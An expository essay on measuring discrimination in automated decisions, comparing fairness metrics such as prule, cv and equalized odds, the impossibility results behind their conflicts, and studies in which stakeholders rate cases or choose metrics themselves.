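# Measuring discrimination from stakeholder judgements: workshops, questionnaires and fitted models

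## Why there is no agreed formula for discrimination

Employers, banks, courts and public agencies use software to sort people, for example by ranking job applicants, approving loans or estimating which defendants will offend again. The results often differ between groups such as women and men. The discrimination that a formula can capture is the degree to which a system treats groups differently. Whether a given degree is acceptable is a separate question. European law also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, as *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) explains. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably on a protected ground such as race or sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Most of the formulas below concern indirect discrimination.

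Researchers have never agreed on one formula for discrimination. Žliobaitė (2015) found no consensus on how to define fairness or measure discrimination, and observed that new papers often introduced a new measure. In *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems*, Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues (2020) reported more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science and described the problem as still open. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) trace the dispute to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and regard it as unresolved after sixty years. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which a small example can illustrate.

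### One set of applicants, several tests

Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply to a firm, and a screening program selects 10 of the men and 3 of the women. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 10/20 = 0.5 for men and 3/10 = 0.3 for women.

Two common measures compare these rates. The first, prule, is the lower rate divided by the higher, which here is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The four-fifths rule in US employment practice uses this ratio. The second, the Calders-Verwer disparity (cv), is the absolute difference between the rates, which here is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Equal rates would give a prule of 1 and a cv of 0.

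Even prule and cv can rank outcomes in opposite order. A firm that takes 10 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women has a prule of 0.5 and a cv of 0.05. Compared with a firm whose prule is 0.6 and cv is 0.2, it does worse on prule but much better on cv. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) report in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* that there is no general consensus on whether absolute or relative measures are preferable; the choice depends on context and subjective judgement.

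Both measures leave out whether the applicants are qualified. Of the applicants, 12 men and 4 women are qualified for the job. The share of a group that is qualified is its base rate, here 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. The program picked 9 qualified men, 1 unqualified man and 3 qualified women. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who get selected, which is 9/12 = 0.75 for men and 3/4 = 0.75 for women, so the gap is zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal true positive rates as a criterion and called it equal opportunity. The 13 selections meet this criterion even though they fail a test of equal selection rates.

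The firm could repair the first failure by selecting five women, which would raise prule to 1 and lower cv to 0. But if only two of the five are qualified, the true positive rate for women drops to 2/4 = 0.5, a gap of 0.25. Hardt and colleagues objected to equal selection rates because a firm can take qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, so long as the percentages match. This can happen unintentionally when the firm has little data on the second group. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) gives a ten-person example in which a classifier accepts exactly half of each of three groups. In one group it accepts two people who do not deserve the outcome and rejects the only one who does.

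A more careful firm would select five women, three of them qualified. Selection rates and true positive rates then both match. But the false positive rates, the shares of unqualified people who get selected, no longer match. They are 1/8 for men and 2/6 for women, so an unqualified woman is much more likely to be selected than an unqualified man.

| Men selected: 9 qualified, 1 unqualified | Women: 3 qualified | Women: 2 qualified, 3 unqualified | Women: 3 qualified, 2 unqualified |
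|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates (men, women) | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| prule | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| cv | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.208 |

### Why the tests cannot all hold at once

A better program would not remove the problem. Everyone whom the firm selects is either qualified or not, so for each group:

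selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves:

difference in selection rates = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The left side is zero only if the base rates are equal or the two error-related rates are equal. In the second case the firm selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery at picking qualified people. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), of the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, prove the result in this form in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They point out that equal selection rates are the usual check in practice because applying it doesn't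 require knowing who was truly qualified.

The best-known version of the conflict concerns COMPAS, a program that gives US courts a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, the same fraction reoffended in both groups. Both claims could be true of the same scores. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can meet three conditions at once only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that reoffenders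 have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a numerical example of this. It applies one cut-off on a calibrated score to two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. A positive prediction is correct about equally often in the two groups (73.1 and 68.5 per cent), but the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 per cent.

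When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no useful system can pass all the standard tests. Some pairs of tests are still compatible, as equal selection rates and equal opportunity are in the last column of the table. Relaxing the tests a little doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues show that as the permitted errors shrink towards zero, the data must come ever closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The theorem is less restrictive when the permitted errors are large, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which condition to give up.

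Requiring a long checklist of compatible tests does not remove the need to choose among criteria. Smola and Smola prove that whenever the data of two groups differ, a system can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate another, even if base rates are equal. Passing the checklist therefore cannot certify that a system meets every possible criterion. The violated criterion may be a comparison that no applicant or employer would care about, so a short agreed list could still serve them well enough, though getting them to agree on it is difficult.

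### What the disagreement is about

All the tests so far are tests of group fairness, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines as requiring some aggregate statistic of a system's results to be equal across predefined groups. Individual fairness instead requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly, a principle that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) expressed mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*. People can still disagree about individual fairness, because someone must first decide how similar any two applicants are for the job. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of such a similarity measure one of the most challenging aspects of their approach.

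People who prefer different tests for discrimination may hold different beliefs about the world. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker would like to know, such as ability, from the imperfect evidence on record, such as test scores. In one worldview, "what you see is what you get", the evidence closely matches the qualities. In another, "we're all equal", the groups have much the same abilities, or a decision-maker should treat them as if they did, so differences in the evidence reflect bias or circumstance.

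At the hiring firm, a manager who takes the first view accepts that 12 men and 4 women are qualified, and checks whether the qualified men and women had equal chances. An applicant who takes the second view doubts the count itself and thinks the gap in selection rates needs explaining. More data of the same kind will not settle their disagreement, because nobody observes ability directly. Her doubt is reasonable in hiring. Bargh and colleagues note that a record of who repaid a loan may be objective, whereas past hiring decisions may carry old discrimination into the labels that a test relies on.

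### What an axiomatic definition would require

An axiomatic definition would derive the measure from a statement, or a short list of statements, that everyone concerned accepts, so nobody would have to pick a formula by taste. Tsang and Shehadeh take this approach. Their axioms include that the measure is zero exactly when all outcomes are equal, that relabelling the parties doesn't change it, and that a small change in outcomes changes it only slightly. For two parties, the full set of axioms allows only a constant times the absolute difference between their outcomes, which for selection rates is cv up to scale.

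The choice of formula depends on which changes in the selection rates should leave the measure unchanged. Someone who thinks that raising both rates by the same amount should have no effect will be led to a difference, while someone who thinks this about doubling both rates will end up with a function of their ratio, like prule.

*Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) derives the same two formulas from logic. It starts from roughly the statement that discrimination is the degree to which two groups are distinguishable in some property, and evaluates it in fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true and there are several sets of rules for combining partial truths. The statement yields the absolute difference in the property between the groups under one set of rules (Łukasiewicz logic), and one minus the ratio under another (Product logic). With selection rates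 as the property, the firm's first list scores 0.2 on the first formula and 0.4 on the second.

The derivation leaves "some property" unspecified. If that property is the true positive rate, the same list scores zero under either logic. The derivation determines how to compare the groups only once people have agreed on what to compare, and the manager and the applicant disagree about that. Speicher and colleagues face the same limit when they borrow indices of income inequality from economics. These indices rest on well-studied axioms, but they can't be computed until someone defines what counts as a benefit. The index tracks selection rates if every selection counts as a benefit, and accuracy if every correct decision does.

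Combining the properties does not help much either. If a formula averaged the gap in selection rates with the gap in true positive rates, for example, the parties would disagree about the weights.

The theorems prove that the tests conflict, but that is no evidence that a given group of employers and applicants would be this divided. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos themselves assume the deadlock, in a worked example with invented answers.

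### Judging cases instead of formulas

People who cannot agree on a general statement may still be able to judge a particular case. A truth value is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a statement such as "this outcome is discriminatory" holds. It need not be a probability. A truth value of 0.4 for the firm's first list means that the list is moderately discriminatory, not that there is a 40 per cent chance that discrimination occurred.

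Such numbers might come from stakeholders, meaning anyone with a recognised say: the people subject to the decisions, experts in the field, policymakers and the system's owners. A reference case is a set of example outcomes an organiser shows them to rate, such as the 30 applicants with the selected ones marked. The label is the truth value the organiser records for that case, either from one person or combined from several. Raters say only how much discrimination they see, and need not decide whether it is acceptable.

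The manager and the applicant can still disagree when they label outcomes. The manager might rate the list with three women at 0.1 and the list with two qualified women among five at 0.5, and the applicant might do the reverse. But they now disagree about the scores for concrete outcomes, and neither has had to defend a formula.

One proposal fits a measure to such labels, so that a computed number reproduces people's judgements. Other proposals define discrimination explicitly. In some, stakeholders choose or write a metric after considering its consequences. In others, the definition is left to law and experts, on the ground that what counts as discrimination should not depend on who happened to be consulted.

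## The case for fitting a measure to people's judgements

People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Native speakers, for example, can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical even when they can't name the mistake. The manager and the applicant at the hiring firm may likewise be unable to write a formula for discrimination that handles difficult cases, but both can look at a list of 30 applicants, 13 of them selected, and rate the selection as not at all, somewhat or very discriminatory.

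If people's judgements follow a pattern, someone else can work out the rule behind them. An organiser collects ratings of several reference cases and computes a few candidate measures for each case, such as the gap in selection rates. The organiser then looks for a function, called the fitted measure, that turns those candidate measures into the ratings. The raters do not have to understand the function, because they can judge it by its results.

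People may find cases easier to judge than formulas. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) draws on earlier research in which members of the public interpreted the same fairness metric differently depending on the explanation they received. A vote on metrics therefore partly reflects how the metrics were explained. A marked list of applicants needs less explaining than a true positive rate, although the way an organiser presents the list can also sway people. In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) remark that lay people often have an intuitive sense of justice, but warn that they may overlook the social structures behind an injustice. Fitting a measure depends on people rating cases consistently, which neither work tested.

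Fitting also avoids the dispute over weights, because the organiser infers them from the ratings and nobody has to defend them. Someone who cares about both the ratio of selection rates and the difference between them can keep both without knowing how much each one matters to them.

The ratings are also specific to a particular setting. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos complain that developers often accept a relative difference of up to 20 per cent in false positive rates. They say this threshold comes from guidance on selection rates for men and women, and that nobody has justified using it for false positive rates. A bank that collects ratings of lending outcomes at least bases its numbers on judgements about lending, but it needs new ratings whenever the setting changes.

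I think the best argument is that people who cannot assess a formula can still assess its output. An applicant who rated a case at 0.4 and learns that the measure returns 0.32 can see how far it departs from her own view, and can object. She cannot judge equal opportunity this way if she has never heard of a true positive rate.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos think discrimination need not be measured with a fixed formula. Ideally, they say, stakeholders would negotiate the measure or a program would learn it from their examples. They would still apply a written definition of fairness on top of the learned measure, because they think responsible AI needs some explainability. The learned measure would give only the degree of discrimination, and the written definition would determine what follows from it.

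### The procedure, step by step

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos set out the procedure in an appendix, using the example of racial discrimination in hiring. They invented the outcomes, the ratings and the results of every negotiation, and no real person took part.

The organiser begins with a questionnaire containing sets of example outcomes that cover a wide range of the situations in which the system will operate. Stakeholders rate the discrimination in each set from 0 to 1, and these ratings become the labels.

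The organiser then needs quantities from which to compute the labels. Since the stakeholders cannot agree on a definition, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos suggest workshops in which stakeholders and experts on bias in the field look for quantities that loosely follow the concerns behind the ratings. In the example, the participants take discrimination to be some unknown combination of disproportionate and unequal representation. The organiser translates this into two candidate measures, 1 − prule and cv, subtracting prule from 1 so that both measures are 0 when selection rates are equal and higher when they differ.

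The questionnaire therefore provides the labels, and the workshop provides the inputs. This separation makes the workshop's job much easier than that of a committee choosing a definition. Workshop members only have to agree that a candidate measure might matter, without deciding which one is right or how much each should count, so the manager and the applicant can each add a measure they favour.

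Once the organiser has labels and inputs, they can fit the measure. If an existing formula reproduces the labels, they can use that. Otherwise they can train a model. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos train a small neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and adjusts the weights until its outputs match the examples. Their text describes "64 hidden layers", which presumably means 64 hidden units. A network of that size with two inputs and one output has 257 adjustable numbers, and they train it on five cases. For simplicity they also check it on those five, so the check does not show how it would score new cases.

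Stakeholders and policymakers come back at this point to examine the fit deviations. A fit deviation is the gap between a label and what the fitted measure returns for the same case. If they find a deviation unacceptable, the organiser can train the network to greater precision or rework the quantities it learns from. In the example they accept the only deviation that arises:

| 1 − prule | cv | Network's output | Do stakeholders accept the deviation? |
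|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No deviation |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | No deviation |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No deviation |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | No deviation |

The network's output then enters a definition of fairness in fuzzy logic, which produces the verdict on the system.

### An impossible case

The third row of the table describes an outcome that cannot occur. Write p for the higher selection rate and q for the lower, and let a stand for 1 − prule and c for cv. Then:

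a = (p − q)/p and c = p − q, so c = a × p

If cv is 0, the two selection rates are equal, so 1 − prule must also be 0, not 0.33. A small cv could have been rounded to 0, but only if the higher selection rate were below about 1.5 per cent, and each case in the example has only a handful of applicants, too few to produce a rate that low.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos make the same mistake when they apply the trained network to a new set of predictions. They give these a prule of 77 per cent and a cv of 0, a combination that is again impossible unless the system selects almost nobody. The network outputs 0.19, as it did for the third row, although 1 − prule is now 0.23 rather than 0.33. The 77 may be a misprint for 67, which would match the row, but a prule of 67 per cent would still be inconsistent with a cv of 0.

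None of this refutes the proposal, but it means the appendix contains no worked evaluation of a realistic system. Anyone running the procedure would be safer starting from lists of applicants and computing the measures from them, because an organiser who starts from pairs of measures can easily write down a pair that no list could produce, and then has nothing to show the raters.

### The same exercise with possible outcomes

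The table below gives a consistent version. It replaces the impossible case with one whose selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4, which also give a 1 − prule of 0.33, with a cv of 0.2. The inputs of the other four cases are unchanged. The labels are again invented and are close to the outputs of the original network.

The simplest fitted measure is a weighted sum of a and c, used in place of a network. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared deviations. Leaving out a constant term ensures that equal selection rates score 0. The result is about 0.27a + 0.74c.

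| Selection rates | a = 1 − prule | c = cv | Invented label | Fitted measure | Fit deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The largest deviation is 8 points on a scale of 100. (The score of 1.01 lies just outside the range of truth values, and an organiser would cap it at 1.)

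Neither candidate measure does nearly as well by itself. The best multiple of cv misses one label by 19 points, and the best multiple of 1 − prule misses one by 31. A more complicated function of a single measure would not solve the problem. For example, a case with selection rates of 1 and 0 has the same prule as a case with rates of 0.2 and 0, but their labels are 1 and 0.4. Any function of prule alone gives both cases the same score, so it must miss one of the labels by at least 30 points. Fitting is most useful in situations like this, where the raters' answers lie between two standard formulas. Adopting either formula after a debate would have described both sides' views poorly.

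A weighted sum is also easy to read. Substituting the selection rates gives:

score = (p − q) × (0.74 + 0.27/p)

The gap between the groups is given more weight when the higher selection rate, p, is low. It is multiplied by about 1.0 when p is 1, 1.3 when p is 0.5 and 2.1 when p is 0.2. Stakeholders could discuss whether they believe this, which they could not do with the 257 numbers inside a network. An organiser who wants people to scrutinise the measure has good reason to try the simple function first.

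The fitted measure can also rank outcomes that prule and cv rank in opposite orders. The firm that selected 50% of the men and 30% of the women scores 0.26. The firm that selected 10 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women scores 0.17, so it ranks as less discriminatory despite its worse prule. This ranking depends entirely on the five labels, so different raters could reverse it.

If the stakeholders reject the 8-point deviation in the last row, a sufficiently flexible function can remove it by matching every label exactly, since the five cases all have different inputs. The closer fit may be mere memorisation, which only a test on unseen cases would reveal.

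### What the two inputs leave out

More training cannot correct every deviation. Since c = a × p, anyone who knows the two inputs, a and c, can calculate the higher selection rate, p = c/a, and then the lower one, q = p − c. For the hiring firm, p = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and q = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The two inputs therefore contain the same information as the two selection rates.

When the selection rates are equal, the inputs prule and cv are both 0 and the division fails, so an employer who takes 90 per cent of each group is indistinguishable from one who takes 1 per cent. The inputs also omit which group had the higher rate. A rater may think it worse to shut out a group with a long history of exclusion than the majority, but a measure fitted to them must score the two cases alike.

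Qualifications are the more serious omission. At the hiring firm, a list with two qualified women among the five selected and a list with three both have selection rates of 0.5 for each group. Every function of prule and cv, including any neural network, therefore gives the two lists the same score. If the manager rates the first list at 0.5 and the second at 0, the best compromise is 0.25, which is off by 0.25 for both lists.

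The weighted sum also leaves out group size. It gives 0.32 both for a firm that hires two of four men and one of four women and for a firm that hires 200 of 400 men and 100 of 400 women. One different decision would have equalised the selection rates at the small firm, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap at the large one. A rater might well be alarmed by the large firm and unconcerned about the small one.

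In the appendix, Krasanakis and Papadopoulos offer two remedies for an unacceptable deviation, more training or different inputs, but do not explain how to choose between them. As these examples show, the organiser can choose by looking for cases with identical inputs but different labels. If two such labels differ by some amount, any fitted measure must miss at least one of them by at least half that amount, and only a new input can reduce that minimum error.

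An obvious input to add for the manager is t, the gap in true positive rates. The formula 0.5c + 2t then reproduces both of the manager's earlier labels (0.1 for the list with three women, 0.5 for the list with two qualified women among five). The applicant's labels for these lists were the reverse, and 2.5c + 0.4t reproduces them. Both formulas give 0 to the list with three qualified women among five.

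The same inputs can represent the judgements of two people who disagree, because their disagreement appears as a difference in weights. Two free weights can reproduce any two labels of this kind, so the exact match is not evidence that either formula is right. The match also does not determine whose weights the firm should use, which is a problem of combining ratings.

New inputs also bring back some of the old dispute. To compute t, someone must decide who was qualified, and the applicant distrusts that count. Adding t to the model would also achieve little unless the cases in the questionnaire show which applicants were qualified, because a rater who sees only who got the job cannot take qualifications into account.

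Leaving out a relevant quantity is a worse mistake than including a doubtful one, at least for what the measure can express. Fitting can give an irrelevant input a weight near zero, but it cannot restore information that the workshop discarded. However, every extra input makes it easier for the model to match a small set of labels by chance.

### What researchers have tried with people

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos leave gathering rigorous answers to future work. They expect numerical ratings to be harder to obtain than qualitative discussion, and they say the minimum number of respondents is an open question.

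The most likely place for a trial was MAMMOth, an EU-funded project on bias in AI that ran from November 2022 to October 2025. It helped fund their paper, and their research centre coordinated the project. *Multi-Attribute, Multimodal Bias Mitigation in AI Systems*, a report on the project's first 18 months from CORDIS, the EU's research-results service, lists measuring bias under fuzzy logic among the project's achievements. The project also consulted people at risk of discrimination. Gibin and colleagues describe a survey, a series of workshops and a ranking exercise, but no step in which anyone fitted a measure to ratings. They mention machine learning only as a way developers could extend people's opinions to similar settings. They also cite a 2025 preprint by Krasanakis and Papadopoulos for the idea of using stakeholder feedback to set thresholds and choose how to compare groups. Going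 by these accounts, the complete procedure is still a proposal.

The survey came closest to the questionnaire step. In April and May 2023 it drew 171 complete answers, through organisations that work with groups such as migrants, ethnic minorities and women at risk of social exclusion. Respondents evaluated three situations:

- A bank's system refuses a loan to a divorced man close to retirement because of his age.
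- An identity check fails to recognise a Black woman.
- A search engine ranks a researcher at a large university above a similar researcher at a small one.

Respondents found the identity check the most unfair. They could evidently compare cases without a formula, as the argument for fitting assumes. But each situation concerned individuals, and respondents did not rate sets of outcomes for two groups. Gibin and colleagues suggest that the identity check stood out because skin colour is a personal characteristic, whereas people hold more mixed views on the factors in the other two situations. If so, the answers depended on the kind of characteristic involved, which a pair of selection rates does not include. Gibin and colleagues do not claim that the sample was representative, and they advise better representation in any later study that aims to extract numerical criteria.

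The six workshops, with 59 participants in all, were broader in scope than the one the procedure needs. After a short training session on AI, participants discussed what a fair outcome would be, what worried them and which groups might suffer. They wanted a human to make the final decision, and they wanted flexibility for personal circumstances. An organiser could not turn the first wish into a candidate measure, because a table of outcomes does not show who made the decisions. The second would require information about people's lives, which Gibin and colleagues point out is varied and has no standard form. A real workshop may therefore raise many concerns that a fitted measure cannot take into account.

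In the ranking exercise, computer scientists selected several quantities that a system could equalise between groups, and worked with social scientists to describe them without mathematics. Forty-eight stakeholders then ranked four of these quantities for lending and for identity verification: the selection rate, the true positive rate, the true negative rate (the share of people who should get a negative result and do) and accuracy. For lending, they preferred equalising the true positive rate over the other three by a statistically significant margin. For identity verification, the project treated the true positive rate, the true negative rate and accuracy as equally important. In both settings, stakeholders cared less about equal selection rates than about the alternatives.

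This was a choice among metrics, which is a rival method to fitting a measure to people's judgements. The project's software also follows the rival method. According to MAMMOth's *Our Analysis*, users of its bias toolkit build a measure by choosing options such as which benefit to protect and how to compare it between groups.

The ranking is still relevant to choosing inputs for a fitted measure. Prule and cv use only selection rates, which these stakeholders cared about less. A lender that offered only these two as inputs would exclude the quantity that the 48 stakeholders ranked first. However, hiring was not one of the settings, and people may answer differently when they rate cases than when they rank descriptions.

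## The case for letting stakeholders choose or write the metric themselves

When a measure is fitted to a stakeholder's judgements, other people's choices also affect the resulting number. An applicant at the hiring firm may help to pick the measures to consider, but the organiser decides what kind of function to fit and how to fit it. If the applicant chooses the metric herself, her demand is on record in a form that anyone can read. For example, the firm can publish the rule that qualified women must have the same chance as qualified men, a rejected applicant can cite it, and an opponent can argue against it.

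Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, object to inferred preferences on similar grounds. Earlier researchers had asked lay people which of two models was more discriminatory, or how they would divide loan money, and inferred from their answers which metric each person favoured. Luo and colleagues accept that this demands less of people, but argue that it also hides the metrics from them, so the inferred preference may misrepresent what they think.

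This argument is stronger against a neural network than against a weighted sum, because stakeholders can read a weighted sum and reject it even though they did not write it. The case for direct choice also depends on the empirical claim that people without technical training can understand metrics well enough to choose among them.

### An early attempt in child welfare

Since 2016, call screeners at the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a program that gives each report a risk score. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) studied what 12 people considered fair in such systems. They showed synthetic versions of the county's cases to four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers.

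They asked whether a fair program should follow each of three rules for five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race. Unawareness means that the program does not use the characteristic. Statistical parity, or equal selection rates, means that the program flags the same share of each group as high risk. Equalized odds means that true positive rates and false positive rates are both equal across groups. Participants endorsed equalized odds in 66.7 per cent of their answers, statistical parity in 43.3 per cent and unawareness in 41.7 per cent. Each participant gave the same answer on equalized odds for all five characteristics, so the 66.7 per cent represents eight people out of 12.

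These percentages are hard to interpret because participants understood the questions differently. Some thought Cheng and colleagues were asking whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, some whether fairness required them, and some whether anyone should force the program to produce them. One parent thought similar rates would be ideal but answered no, because a program could be fair without them. Another answered no because balancing the rates on purpose would mean "manipulating the situation". A tally treats these two parents as agreeing, so votes on an explicit metric can still be ambiguous.

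Participants also disagreed when they judged cases. They compared 14 pairs and said whether the program should give one case priority over the other. A majority agreed on 11 pairs, but all 12 people agreed on only one.

### Eight metrics for one set of loans

Luo's group, at the University of Glasgow and the technology company Fujitsu, has since run three larger studies, all using German Credit, a standard research dataset. It describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 characteristics, such as age, job and savings, and labels each applicant's credit as good or bad. In each study, the researchers trained a simple model to predict the label from a weighted sum of these characteristics, and it was right 76 per cent of the time. The participants had no AI training and took part as people such a model might assess.

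All three studies offered the same eight metrics. In the table, "approved" means that the model predicts good credit.

| Metric | What it requires | What someone needs to know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (another name for statistical parity) | Equal selection rates | Who was approved |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | Also whose credit was really good |
| Predictive equality | Equal false positive rates | The same |
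| Equalized odds | Equal true positive and false positive rates | The same |
| Outcome test | The same share of approved applicants in each group really have good credit | The same |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal selection rates among people who share a relevant characteristic, such as type of job | Who was approved, and each person's job |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same decision for a person if, say, their gender were different | What the model predicts for an altered application |
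| Consistency | Similar decisions for similar people | Everyone's characteristics |

The last three turned out to be the favourites in the first study. Conditional statistical parity can separate lenders that look identical on selection rates alone. Suppose two lenders each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men in skilled jobs | Men in unskilled jobs | Women in skilled jobs | Women in unskilled jobs |
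|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A approves | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 30 of 40 | 15 of 60 |
| Lender B approves | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

Both lenders approve 65 men and 45 women, so both have a cv of 0.2 and a prule of 0.69. But lender A approves 75 per cent of skilled and 25 per cent of unskilled applicants whatever their gender, which satisfies conditional statistical parity for type of job. At lender B, the approval rate for women is 20 percentage points lower than for men in both types of job.

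Luo and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness by changing only one characteristic in each application and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. If switching gender alters 6 predictions out of 200, the score is 97 per cent. A model that never uses gender scores 100 per cent, even if it approves far fewer women because they have lower savings. A fuller, causal version of the metric would also change any characteristics that depend on gender. The simpler version that participants saw is close to unawareness, the rule that had the least support in the child-welfare study.

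Consistency compares the model's decision on each applicant with its decisions on the five most similar applicants. If the model approves an applicant and four of her five neighbours, her score is 1 − |1 − 0.8| = 0.8, and the metric is the average score over all applicants. Someone must still decide what makes two applicants similar, a difficulty that five participants in the first study noticed.

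### Three teams that had to agree

For *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 47, all but one with a university degree. In individual one-hour sessions with a researcher, participants used a program that explained the metrics through text, charts and examples of individual applicants, then ranked their three favourites. Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six counterfactual fairness and five consistency, including two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Equal opportunity and equalized odds got one first place each. Demographic parity is the most widely used metric in research, but nobody put it first and only two people ranked it at all.

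Supporters of conditional statistical parity wanted to compare people in similar jobs or with similar savings, while supporters of counterfactual fairness thought that age, gender and foreign-worker status should not affect anyone's result. One woman rejected conditional statistical parity because age affects employment and credit history, so comparing people with the same history is unfair to young people. Her objection is similar to that of the applicant at the hiring firm, who does not accept the count of qualified women.

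The researchers then formed three teams of six, separating people with similar rankings so that each team would have something to negotiate. Each team had an hour to settle on a metric that every member approved, and the researchers did not intervene.

The first team decided mostly by voting. It chose to apply metrics to subgroups, such as young women, instead of to one characteristic at a time, and discarded the metrics with the least support. Three members then favoured conditional statistical parity and three favoured counterfactual fairness. One member argued that group metrics would lead a bank to favour a woman over a man with the same income. Another replied that only a selfish person would look at individual fairness alone. The team settled on conditional statistical parity as the general test, with counterfactual fairness as a second check to use when somebody complained.

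In the second team, members took turns defending their rankings, but nobody changed their mind. A vote on a joint top three failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed grouping people by conditional statistical parity and applying an individual metric within the groups. Five members wanted counterfactual fairness as the individual metric and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team adopted both.

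Two members dominated the third team's debate, one defending counterfactual fairness and the other conditional statistical parity. The defender of counterfactual fairness prevailed by arguing that a bank should eliminate bias before it considers employment. The team chose the same two metrics as the first team but ranked counterfactual fairness higher.

Luo and colleagues conclude that stakeholders can reach a consensus without help from researchers. The teams did reach one, but the task made a hybrid metric likely, because each team had to agree unanimously and adding a metric let everyone keep a favourite. The woman who proposed the second team's compromise had earlier called conditional statistical parity unfair. In the third team, three members supported counterfactual fairness and two opposed them, while the sixth, who had ranked conditional statistical parity first, did not attend.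 In teams this small, one absence could have changed the order of the metrics.

The order matters because the two metrics can conflict. A bank that removes gender from its model satisfies counterfactual fairness as the study measured it. If women in skilled jobs have lower savings than men in skilled jobs, the model may still approve the women less often. The bank can close that gap by ignoring savings, which probably makes its predictions worse, or by treating men and women differently, which violates counterfactual fairness. The first and third teams ranked the metrics in opposite orders, so they would give the bank different advice.

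### Different metrics for different characteristics

The next study, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), dropped the negotiation and gave individuals more freedom. Thirty people each worked through the German Credit data for nearly two hours. They chose which characteristics to protect, matched each with a metric and said how much deviation they would tolerate. If none of the eight metrics suited them, they could describe their own.

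The researchers analysed responses from 26 of the 30 participants. The other four judged the model by whether it used the right information to work out who could repay, rather than by its results. Leaving them out made sense in a study of outcomes, but the findings therefore describe only people who already accepted that outcomes were what should be measured.

The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a characteristic and a metric:

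| Metric | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| Custom metrics | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Predictive equality and the outcome test account for the remaining three. The table counts pairs rather than people, and participants selected between one and 11 characteristics, so those with longer lists had more influence on the totals.

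Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different characteristics. One person used consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign-worker status, conditional statistical parity for gender and a custom metric for the purpose of the loan. Participants tended to choose counterfactual fairness for characteristics they considered irrelevant, including whether the applicant had registered a telephone, which 15 people wanted to check. For foreign-worker status, participants most often chose equalized odds, because it covers applicants with both good and bad credit.

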